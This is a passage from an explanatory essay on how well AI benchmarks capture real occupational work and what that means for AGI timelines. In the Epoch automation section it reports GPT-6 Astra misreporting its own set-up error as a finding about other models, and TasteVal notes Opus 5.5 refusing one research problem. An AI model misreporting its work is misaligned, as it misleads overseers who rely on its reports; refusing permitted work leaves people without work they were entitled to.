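The problem is less severe for general activities than for task statements. O\*NET rates activities such as negotiating for whole occupations, so they count towards the total even if no task statement mentions them. This allowed Wang and colleagues to find a shortage of tests for interacting with others, part of which they would have missed with a map based only on task statements. But the list of activities still omits knowledge specific to one workplace, such as knowing that a bank's risk committee reads only the first page.

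### Do general abilities transfer?

A driving test covers only a few streets, but people who pass it can drive on others too. If AI's abilities carry over between jobs in a similar way, a benchmark suite doesn't need to sample every job, and the gaps in its coverage matter much less.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which represent paid professional or agentic work. Zhu predicted scores on each of these four from a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks. The predictions accounted for about 77% of the variation across the four as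 a group. Wan and colleagues also found that models ranked in much the same order on work that people already bring to chatbots as on work for which the researchers had found few real examples.

These results mostly show how models rank against each other, but a forecaster also needs to know how well they do the work. The best model at programming could also be the best at calming an angry client and still fail with most clients. The correlations also come only from work that somebody has managed to turn into a benchmark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models, and treated this partly as a weakness of the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *ORQA* (2026), which tests occupational knowledge, cautions that a high score on an abstract benchmark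 doesn't necessarily mean a model could help a mechanic or a nurse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves, and everything else improves with it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but untested work would improve without special effort only in the deep one. In the contingent world, developers would need a reason to train for it, and they have less reason to train for a competence that appears on no list.

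The evidence so far is mixed. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 did better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level would suggest, which fits the contingent view a little better. However, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably never trained them on. They also write software nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones. But puzzles and code are easy to check, and Epoch AI says it is unclear how far these gains extend to work that is harder to verify.

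A better test would use work that benchmarks have neglected, such as getting two departments to agree on what to tell a client. Researchers could keep the cases secret, have experienced people judge the results, and predict each new model's score in advance from its general level of performance. They would need to predict the score itself, because a correct ranking of the models wouldn't show how well any of them does the work. An accurate prediction would still be somewhat ambiguous evidence, since a developer might have trained its model on similar work without disclosing it. But if a model did much worse than predicted on this work while scoring near the top everywhere else, it would be hard to argue that testing a few kinds of work is enough.

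## What is lost when a job is turned into a test?

A benchmark item can match a task on O\*NET's list and still leave out much of what makes the task hard. Whoever turns the task into a test has to write down what the client wants, collect the files and decide what counts as a good result, much of which the worker would do in an ordinary job.

OpenAI's GDPval is a useful example because OpenAI took more care than most benchmark builders to keep the work realistic and published a detailed account of how it did so. Other tests restore some of what GDPval removes, and AI has usually done worse on them.

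### From an occupation to a test item

For *GDPval*, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. A language model labelled each of an occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, with more weight given to tasks that were relevant, important or frequent. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

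An occupation could qualify for GDPval with up to 40% of its work done away from a computer, and GDPval tests none of that work. One experienced nurse praised the healthcare tasks for demanding attention to a physician's words, clinical accuracy and professional formatting. Nurses need all of this, but it sounds like the skill of writing up notes, which is a very different skill from noticing that a patient "just looked wrong".

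OpenAI then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to write the tasks, accepting fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished piece of work. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The AI gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces another spreadsheet.

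At least three people reviewed every task. One of them, from the same occupation, had to confirm that a colleague could complete it using only the context provided. This requirement is fair to the AI, but like the completeness check that Wan and colleagues ran on their AI-written tests, it removes the work of finding out what the client has left out. The request to the lawyer advising the bank would have to mention the trial sales of the savings product, so the test's writer would have done the hardest part of the lawyer's job before the AI started.

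A task also needs a deliverable, because graders must have something to compare. This favours work that ends in a file. Talking a customer out of cancelling an order produces no file unless somebody changes the task to drafting an email to the customer.

To grade the work, experts in the occupation compared the AI's deliverable with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour. The experts could judge style and relevance, which a fixed marking scheme might have missed, as well as accuracy. The blinding was imperfect, partly because one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

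In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional on 47.6% of the 220 tasks that OpenAI used for its published scores. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, tests newer models on an adapted version of the test that ranks models against each other, so its scores don't show how often a model matches a professional.

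### Finding out what the job is

According to its paper, GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. These exclusions cover most of the relational and articulation work that O\*NET's task statements also tend to miss, so a forecaster could learn little about either kind of work from even a very high GDPval score.

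It is less clear that the test excludes tacit knowledge. A finance professional described the tasks as situations that "only someone with years of experience in the field would fully comprehend", and a lawyer said the legal ones included ambiguous facts and business goals. An AI that produces a good memo for such a task must have some equivalent of the professional's experience. The test mostly removes the work of discovering what the memo should be about.

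In a small experiment, OpenAI rewrote the requests to leave out guidance such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new requests were on average 42% as long as the originals. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on them and particularly struggled to work out the context.

This is some of the most direct evidence that part of the work is already done when a task comes with a detailed brief. The evidence would be stronger if professionals had also attempted the shorter versions, because some of the missing guidance, such as the preferred format, was a matter of the client's taste. A person would normally ask the client about that, but neither version of the test allows questions.

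Some tests make the AI search for the context instead. APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark for investment banking, consulting and corporate law, puts the relevant documents in a file system that also contains duplicates, half-finished projects and material about other clients. Brand and Burnham think this makes the test more realistic, although they can't tell how closely the file system resembles a real office's. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. The clutter can't fully explain the low score, because the task writers also used AI to make the tasks harder.

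*DAYJOB* (2026) is a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Its instructions are incomplete, and the most important problem may be one that nobody mentioned. In one task, a client had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't warn her, as a good accountant probably would have, that she would lose the tax break if the sale were delayed past the end of August 2027.

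Epoch AI tested AI models on the work of its own staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would have, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

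*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch's researchers graded AI models' work against the standards they would apply to a colleague. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could comfortably hand the task over. If a person had submitted any of the models' work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes.

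The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the request was clear, than at tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that could be run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models under test too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

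GPT-6 Astra could presumably have explained that a low limit can cut off an answer, but it did not consider its own set-up as a possible cause when the results looked strange. This is a problem of interpretation, much like the ones Orr's copier technicians dealt with over lunch. Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and AI researchers may have unusual standards for charts. But the test restores something GDPval deliberately removes, and the failures were concentrated there.

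### Whole projects with no client to ask

The Remote Labor Index uses work that somebody paid for. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts them at more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Experienced freelancers on Upwork supplied past projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work they delivered. One project was to use photographs to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of its features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it.

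Human evaluators judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reports that the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the test came out in October 2025. The latest published figure is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the update to July 2026 and gives the figure as 16.1%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

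These projects take 29 hours on average, much longer than GDPval's tasks, but they cover a narrow range of work. Brand and Burnham explain that evaluators must be able to judge the result by looking at it or listening to it, so the collection leans heavily towards design, video, audio and 3D models. This rules out most advice, as well as work whose value appears only later. Reviewers also removed identifying details and checked that the instructions and materials were complete. As in GDPval, the AI receives everything it needs and nothing else. This distorts the job less here, because freelancers usually know less about a client's business than employees do.

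The test also removes the conversation with the client. A freelancer can ask what the client meant by "modern", or send a draft and find out that the client hates it, while the AI gets only a fixed brief. The comparison may be a little unfair to the AI, since the freelancer's final version could reflect client comments that were never added to the brief.

The Center for AI Safety's latest set-up restores a simulated form of revision. One AI agent does the work, another criticises it as a demanding client would, and the first revises until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. This improved the results, because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. But the critic has only the same brief, so it can notice a stuttering animation but not a problem that only the client would know about, such as that the company's founder dislikes green.

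### Passing the test and getting the work accepted

Programming allows a cleaner comparison, because the same piece of work can be both tested automatically and reviewed by a person. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The AI writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it works. In practice, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, would then read the change and accept it or ask for revisions.

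METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) restored that step. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into "main" means accepting it.) METR, which evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Nearly all the changes had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

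Maintainers can be too strict, so METR also gave them 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed those tests.

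Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. An automatic test can't easily detect the last two faults, which matter to the people who will maintain the code for years. The conventions are also local knowledge, since they differ between projects and a newcomer often learns them by having work sent back.

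The AI models had no chance to learn them that way, because METR's test has no second round. METR says it hasn't found a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now several generations old. The original human fixes were also short, averaging about 17 lines. METR had previously done a comparison with changes averaging over 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the work.

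Replacing human judges with AI also causes problems in design work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until the overall success rate it gave four older models matched the rate from human judges. When applied to two newer models, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture from that model. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect it, which takes some of the same skills as doing the project.

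Judging quality also costs time, and GDPval's figures make it possible to work out how much. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do one of the scored tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If the professional reviews the AI's work and redoes it whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is:

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GDPval measures the quality of the deliverable but not the work of checking it, which a person still has to do. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a professional, taking only 4 or 5 minutes, but only 39% of its attempts were good enough. Counting the time to review each attempt and redo the failed ones, the expected time was about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Even if every attempt were good enough, the process would be at most about 3.6 times faster, as long as someone still spent 109 minutes checking.

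The tests differ mainly in who does the surrounding work:

| Test | Finding the context | Clarifying the request | Revising after feedback | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Supplied in the request and files | Not possible | None | Experts compare it with a professional's work |
| Remote Labor Index | Supplied in the brief and files | Not possible | From an AI critic | People judge it as a client would |
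| Epoch Automation Reports | AI starts with a new employee's context | No human help | None | Epoch applies its standards for staff |
| METR's comparison | AI has to search the project's code | Not possible | None | Maintainers decide whether to accept it |

None of the four lets the AI ask a person a question. This is a large omission, because the lawyer in the bank example would often need to call someone.

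### Is the competence missing, or is the test unfair?

A model may do worse on a more realistic test because it lacks a competence that the less realistic one didn't require. It may also have had poor tools, been denied access to something it needed, or faced an unreasonable grader.

Poor tools were a serious problem in the early results from the Remote Labor Index. Models had a one-hour limit, and their computers had little of the relevant software. The organisers later extended the time and installed more programs, but Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. In the latest round, each model had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. Fable 5 scored two and a half times as much as GPT-5.5 with broadly similar tools, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run. Models are still at some disadvantage because the computers run Linux, which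 Photoshop doesn't support, but this seems unlikely to explain failure on five projects out of six.

Instructions can matter as much as software. On GDPval, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its work, including by converting documents to images and looking at them. The share of attempts in which GPT-5 inspected its output rose from 15% to 97%, and the stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The results of this prompt and some other changes to the set-up show that part of GPT-5's apparent lack of judgement was a failure to look at its output. Whether that counts as a missing competence depends partly on the definition, since a professional checks a document without being told, but a written checklist that works for any task is an easy remedy.

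Effort may have a similar effect. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the adapted GDPval, which uses the same Elo scale as chess rankings. With that gap, the older model would be expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra did better on several other tests, so it is unlikely to be less able in general. It took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, and may simply have stopped too soon. But knowing when to stop is part of open-ended judgement, so stopping too soon would still be partly a failure of competence.

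Lack of access explains less. GDPval's shorter requests didn't say where to find the data, but the data was still in the files. Epoch gave its models accounts and the context a new employee would have. But a new employee can also ask colleagues questions, and may take weeks to become useful. Comparing a model's first attempt with an established employee's normal standard probably exaggerates the difference. A fairer comparison would let both ask questions and revise their work, and measure how much of other people's time each used.

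METR's study gives the best estimate of the effect of strict graders. Adjusting for strictness narrowed the gap between the maintainers' acceptance rate and the test scores from 35 points to 24, so fussiness and inconsistency among the maintainers could explain about a third of it. The graders in GDPval were inconsistent too. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings favoured the AI's version, while about 29% called it bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was that the AI's work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's, so a model can lose to a professional with 14 years of experience and still produce something a client would use.

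The tests are unfair to the models, so a forecaster who reads 15.8% as the share of freelance work that today's models could ever handle would be too pessimistic. But the unfairness leaves much of their failure unexplained. A better tool would not have made GPT-6 Astra question its own experiment, and Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the chart style it failed to match. The evidence for a missing competence is strongest for noticing problems unprompted and for telling good work from passable work. It is much weaker for clarifying requests and responding to a client's comments, because these tests never gave the models a chance to try.

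### How fast the realistic scores are rising

Scores have kept rising even on tests that restore some realism. The top score on the Remote Labor Index grew more than sixfold in about nine months. Part of that increase came from better tools and the critic, so it overstates how much the models themselves improved, but Fable 5 still scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round. In Epoch's first attempt to automate a researcher's job, in February 2026, AI failed every task. By October, the best models were meeting about two-thirds of the standards on a larger set of tasks. These two results can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they use different tasks and measures.

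Scores on tests that require finished, acceptable work can also rise suddenly. Suppose a client has 20 requirements, and an AI meets each of them 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per requirement, that rises to about 82%. This small improvement in reliability would hardly show in an average like Epoch's 65%, but it would more than double the share of projects that the client accepts. The effect is weaker in practice because real mistakes tend to cluster, but it is still a reason to expect acceptance rates to stay low for a while and then climb quickly.

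Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that neither of these newest models, nor any of four others, yet met the standard for employees at Epoch. They may be closer to it in more controlled settings. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test in which AI agents work through a simulated nine-hour day, with changing responsibilities and company rules to follow. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. A forecaster who tested a typical model instead of the best one would therefore get a very different impression of how well AI copes with a working day.

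Epoch's average also leaves out some of the progress. The researchers dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

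## Can AI already do the work that the lists omit?

In 2026, researchers tested some of the competences missing from the lists, and the best AI model beat the best human experts at one of them, choosing and interpreting experiments. This result contradicts the common assumption that AI lacks any competence the lists omit. The assumption sounds reasonable because if nobody can describe a piece of work well enough to list it, it seems that nobody should be able to automate it either.

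### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor cited Polanyi's remark that the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. He argued, as he had with Levy and Murnane in 2003, that tasks stay with people if nobody can state their rules. He thought this explained much of the history of computing, and he expected machines to still have great difficulty with tasks that need adaptability, common sense or creativity.

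The argument fails if a machine can learn the rules without anyone stating them. Autor noted that computer scientists were trying to overcome the paradox by building machines that learn from human examples.

Robots have since learned manual skills this way. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer recalls thinking that a robot would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only vision. In this kind of training, a person steers a robot through the task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings, so nobody has to explain how hard to press.

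To learn from examples, an AI needs records of people doing the work, or a chance to practise it, and some sign of which attempts were good. Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how easily they meet these requirements. Somatic knowledge, such as balance, shows in the body's movements, so demonstrations can convey a lot of it. Relational knowledge, which people could state but don't, is available only if someone has recorded it or shares it with the AI. Copier manuals would not have taught an AI that a faulty dicorotron could cause error E053, because they didn't mention it. An AI with the broken machine and time to experiment might have discovered it the same way the technician did.

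It is less clear whether AI has collective knowledge. A language model has read far more of what its society has written than any person could, so it may have picked up many shared standards. If bakers supplied photographs of loaves they had accepted and rejected, a model could probably learn how much variation is acceptable now. But if customers began to prefer a darker crust, they would tell the baker, while the model would need new examples. Examples may not be enough, though. Fable 5.1 had plenty of Epoch's charts to learn from and still produced a cluttered one.

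### Choosing experiments

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean the judgement that separates a good researcher from a merely competent one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark tests experiment design and interpretation, but not the choice of problems, on eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences.

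The model under test describes each experiment only in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code on a single graphics processor and reports back. The model reads the report and proposes the next experiment. The cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The main measure is a ratio:

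compute multiplier = processor time the expert needs to reach a score / processor time the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3. It refused one of the eight problems, and results differed greatly between problems, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval is above 1, and the model was compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, so this is good evidence of superior judgement within the test. An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

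The experts still had some better habits than Fable 5.1. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a good result was luck. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs together and so rarely abandoned an idea halfway through.

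TasteVal measures a real competence, but under conditions that make it easy to grade. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the problem, programmer, hardware, time limits and scoring rule constant. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the model receives a reliable sign of progress after each submission. In most research, somebody has to work out what counts as progress, which is part of framing the problem.

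To test how much seeing the scoring rule helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the problems and gave those to two older models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drop could be chance. The experts never tried this version, so it might have slowed them down too. In almost every run the models still built their own test data, and Opus 5.0 often chose public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden set.

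Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. None of the experts' submissions met this standard either. Of these, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known one and 8% changed the structure of a borrowed one. Forty hours on one processor may be a poor setting for invention by either people or AI, so these results may not show that AI can only refine existing ideas.

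### Choosing the problem

*TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, calls the design and interpretation of experiments "tactical" taste. TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it tests tactical taste but not the ability to choose a problem.

Mathematics has the same division between coming up with a problem and solving it. When an AI proves a famous conjecture, it has done something very hard, but mathematicians picked the conjecture and agreed that it was worth proving. The mathematician in the WORKBank survey saw coming up with the problem as part of the work, and even a very difficult proof doesn't show whether an AI could have proposed the conjecture.

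Anthropic has tested a small part of this competence with a benchmark called TASTE, in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. The score is how often the model's pick matches that of experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that other researchers make the same pick 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model in the test, did so 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it didn't. The benchmark has 92 pairs, so 60% is about 55 matches, compared with the 46 expected from guessing.

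That is a weak result for AI, but the standard it was measured against is also questionable. When researchers first rated the proposals, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their ratings and Anthropic kept only the confident ones. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, TASTE also scores models against what experts prefer, not against how the research turned out, so an AI with unusually good judgement could score lower for disagreeing with the experts. And picking the better of two proposals doesn't show that a model could have come up with either, since Opus 4.6 generated them with a prompt that researchers had designed.

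Owen answers "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from another benchmark, InnovationEval. This is compatible with the TasteVal results, because a model can beat experts at choosing the next experiment and still fail at some other part of research.

### Handling objects

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times each, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

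The overall figure hides enormous differences between tasks:

| Task | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last key presses match the melody | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, with the robot's hands away | Five dishes ended in the rack in 90 attempts by all models |
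| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | No model finished with a single item in the machine |

Someone who read only one-line descriptions of these tasks might well have guessed the reverse order, since more people can load a washing machine than play a melody. The piano task is also easier than its description suggests, because the test scores which keys the robot pressed and not how the music sounded. The dishwasher test is closer to the real competence, because an owner would care mostly about where the dish ends up.

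Scores on physical robots are lower but rising quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt. Other models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

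A low score may partly reflect how engineers connected the model to the robot, so a better connection could raise scores without any change in the model. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for the robot.

Even a perfect score on these tasks would leave much of the bodily skill used at work untested. The tests involve boxes, plants and crockery, while a massage therapist works on a person who may tense up or fall asleep, and has to feel the difference.

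### Learning a workplace

A new employee becomes more useful over months by learning how a particular office works. Most AI models don't change between tasks, but the software around them can save notes and reusable procedures for the model to read later. Researchers are testing whether this amounts to learning on the job.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the most job-like of these tests. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments each, covering 89 roles. In one sequence, an engineer's team uses an old version of a computer chip's design. The AI first lists the faults that newer versions have fixed, then diagnoses one of them, adapts the fixes, gets them through a security review and finally writes a notice for customers. Each assignment builds on the earlier ones, and the AI must pass it before attempting the next.

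The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, with one chance to revise after feedback. These figures make AI look worse than it did on the assignments it reached. Each assignment has about 27 requirements and the AI must meet all of them, and one failure also counts as failing every later assignment in the sequence. If a system passes each assignment it reaches with probability p, its overall pass rate is:

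(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

If p is 76%, this comes to about 47% and the system finishes about 25% of the sequences, which is close to the actual results. So the best system probably passed about three-quarters of the assignments it attempted.

A high pass rate doesn't show that the AI learned anything, since a good enough model could pass every assignment without remembering the last one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice, with and without its memory of earlier problems:

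gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a model scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. In one task, the AI answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names, and the tables change halfway through. A system that learns should need fewer searches as it goes on and notice when its old knowledge is out of date.

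The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. It beat both special memory software and the same model with a notepad. Models often failed to correct early mistakes even when the feedback showed they were wrong. But these models are several generations old, and newer ones learn better. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Neon, got much better at a board game by playing it ten times. No earlier model had done so, and the three improved almost as much as people did.

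Some of the remaining failures come from the memory software. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that had stored the right rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six notes before seeing each puzzle. The rule it needed was among them in 40 of 154 cases. Lorica also describes an older model that kept 413 memory files and a newer one that kept ten but got much further because it saved plans and tested rules. Choosing what to write down seems to be a large part of using memory well, and newer models may be better at it.

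All these tests give clear feedback soon after each attempt, which many workplaces don't. Over several years, the bank's lawyer may notice that nobody ever asks about the second page, and learn that the risk committee reads only the first. An AI could store that fact in one line, but none of these tests measures whether it would notice it.

### Working with other people

These tests measure very little of the work that people do with one another. TasteVal doesn't require the model to coordinate with others in real time. *Continual Learning Exam* includes some articulation work, such as merging colleagues' changes and arranging meetings around people's preferences, but it takes place in simulated software, where nobody can take offence or quietly decide not to cooperate.

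Tact in a single written exchange would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could collect human and AI replies to an angry customer and ask people to choose the best one without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. This would not measure the kind of trust that Orr's technicians built over years of visits, and that they worried colleagues might damage. To study trust, researchers could randomly assign clients to an AI or a human adviser, then check after a year which clients had stayed and what they had been willing to admit to their adviser.

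Task inventories cover relational work poorly, but that is no reason to think AI would do it badly. Language models have learned from huge numbers of written conversations, including arguments, apologies and negotiations. The reply to Polanyi, that machines can learn tacit skills from examples, therefore applies to relational work at least as well as it does to spreading peanut butter. However, models have seen far fewer examples of what people leave unsaid in a meeting.

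The tests also provide little evidence about whether AI can take responsibility for a result. Part of that competence is knowing whether the work is sound enough to sign, and Fable 5.1's failure to repeat its experiments suggests that it was less careful about this than the best experts.

The evidence for the seven competences that task statements tend to omit is therefore very uneven:

| Competence | Does AI have it? | What remains untested or unsolved |
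|---|---|---|
| Open-ended judgement | Yes for choosing experiments towards a set goal; only weak evidence for choosing goals | Proposing a problem worth years of work |
| Tacit knowledge | In part, including some manual skills | Handling dishes and laundry reliably, and touching people |
| Interpretation and problem framing | In part | Finding out from a person what the task is |
| Learning a workplace | In part, over a series of related tasks | Months of slow and unclear feedback |
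| Articulation work | Barely measured | Getting people to agree |
| Relational work | Not measured by these tests | Trust that builds over many encounters |
| Answering for the result | Not measured by these tests | Defending the work years later |

### How testing changes the list

A benchmark is a task inventory, so a competence becomes listed once somebody builds a test for it. *TastyBench* described research taste as less studied than engineering skill, and by October 2026 both TasteVal and TASTE were measuring parts of it. The work that counts as unlisted therefore changes from year to year. No evidence could disprove the claim that AI can't do unlisted work if the people making it drop each competence as soon as AI passes a test of it.

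AI may do less well at the competences researchers test next, because researchers tend to start with those that are easiest to grade. These may also be the easiest for AI to learn, since a clear score is useful for training as well as testing. *Continual Learning Exam* even suggests that developers use its assignments to train models. A new test can also make a competence look better covered than it is. For example, TasteVal tests the choice of experiments but supplies the problems, so a forecaster who marks research taste as "tested" may forget that choosing problems was left out.

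Research taste may be an exception to the idea that AI only gets good at what developers train it on. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training for it directly, in which case the improvement would be a by-product of general progress. That would support Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which untested competences improve along with tested ones. But AI companies want models that are good at AI research, and the models have plenty of published research to learn from. Neither is true of reconciling a bank's tax advice with its regulatory advice, so progress in research taste is only modest evidence about that kind of work.

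## How do the gaps bias AGI timelines?

An AGI forecast will be too early if it ignores work that AI will take longer to master than the tasks in the inventory. Yet most forecasters have recently predicted dates that were too late, because AI improved on the inventory's tasks faster than they expected. These errors offset each other, at least in part, so correcting only one can make a forecast less accurate.

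### From about 230 tasks to a date

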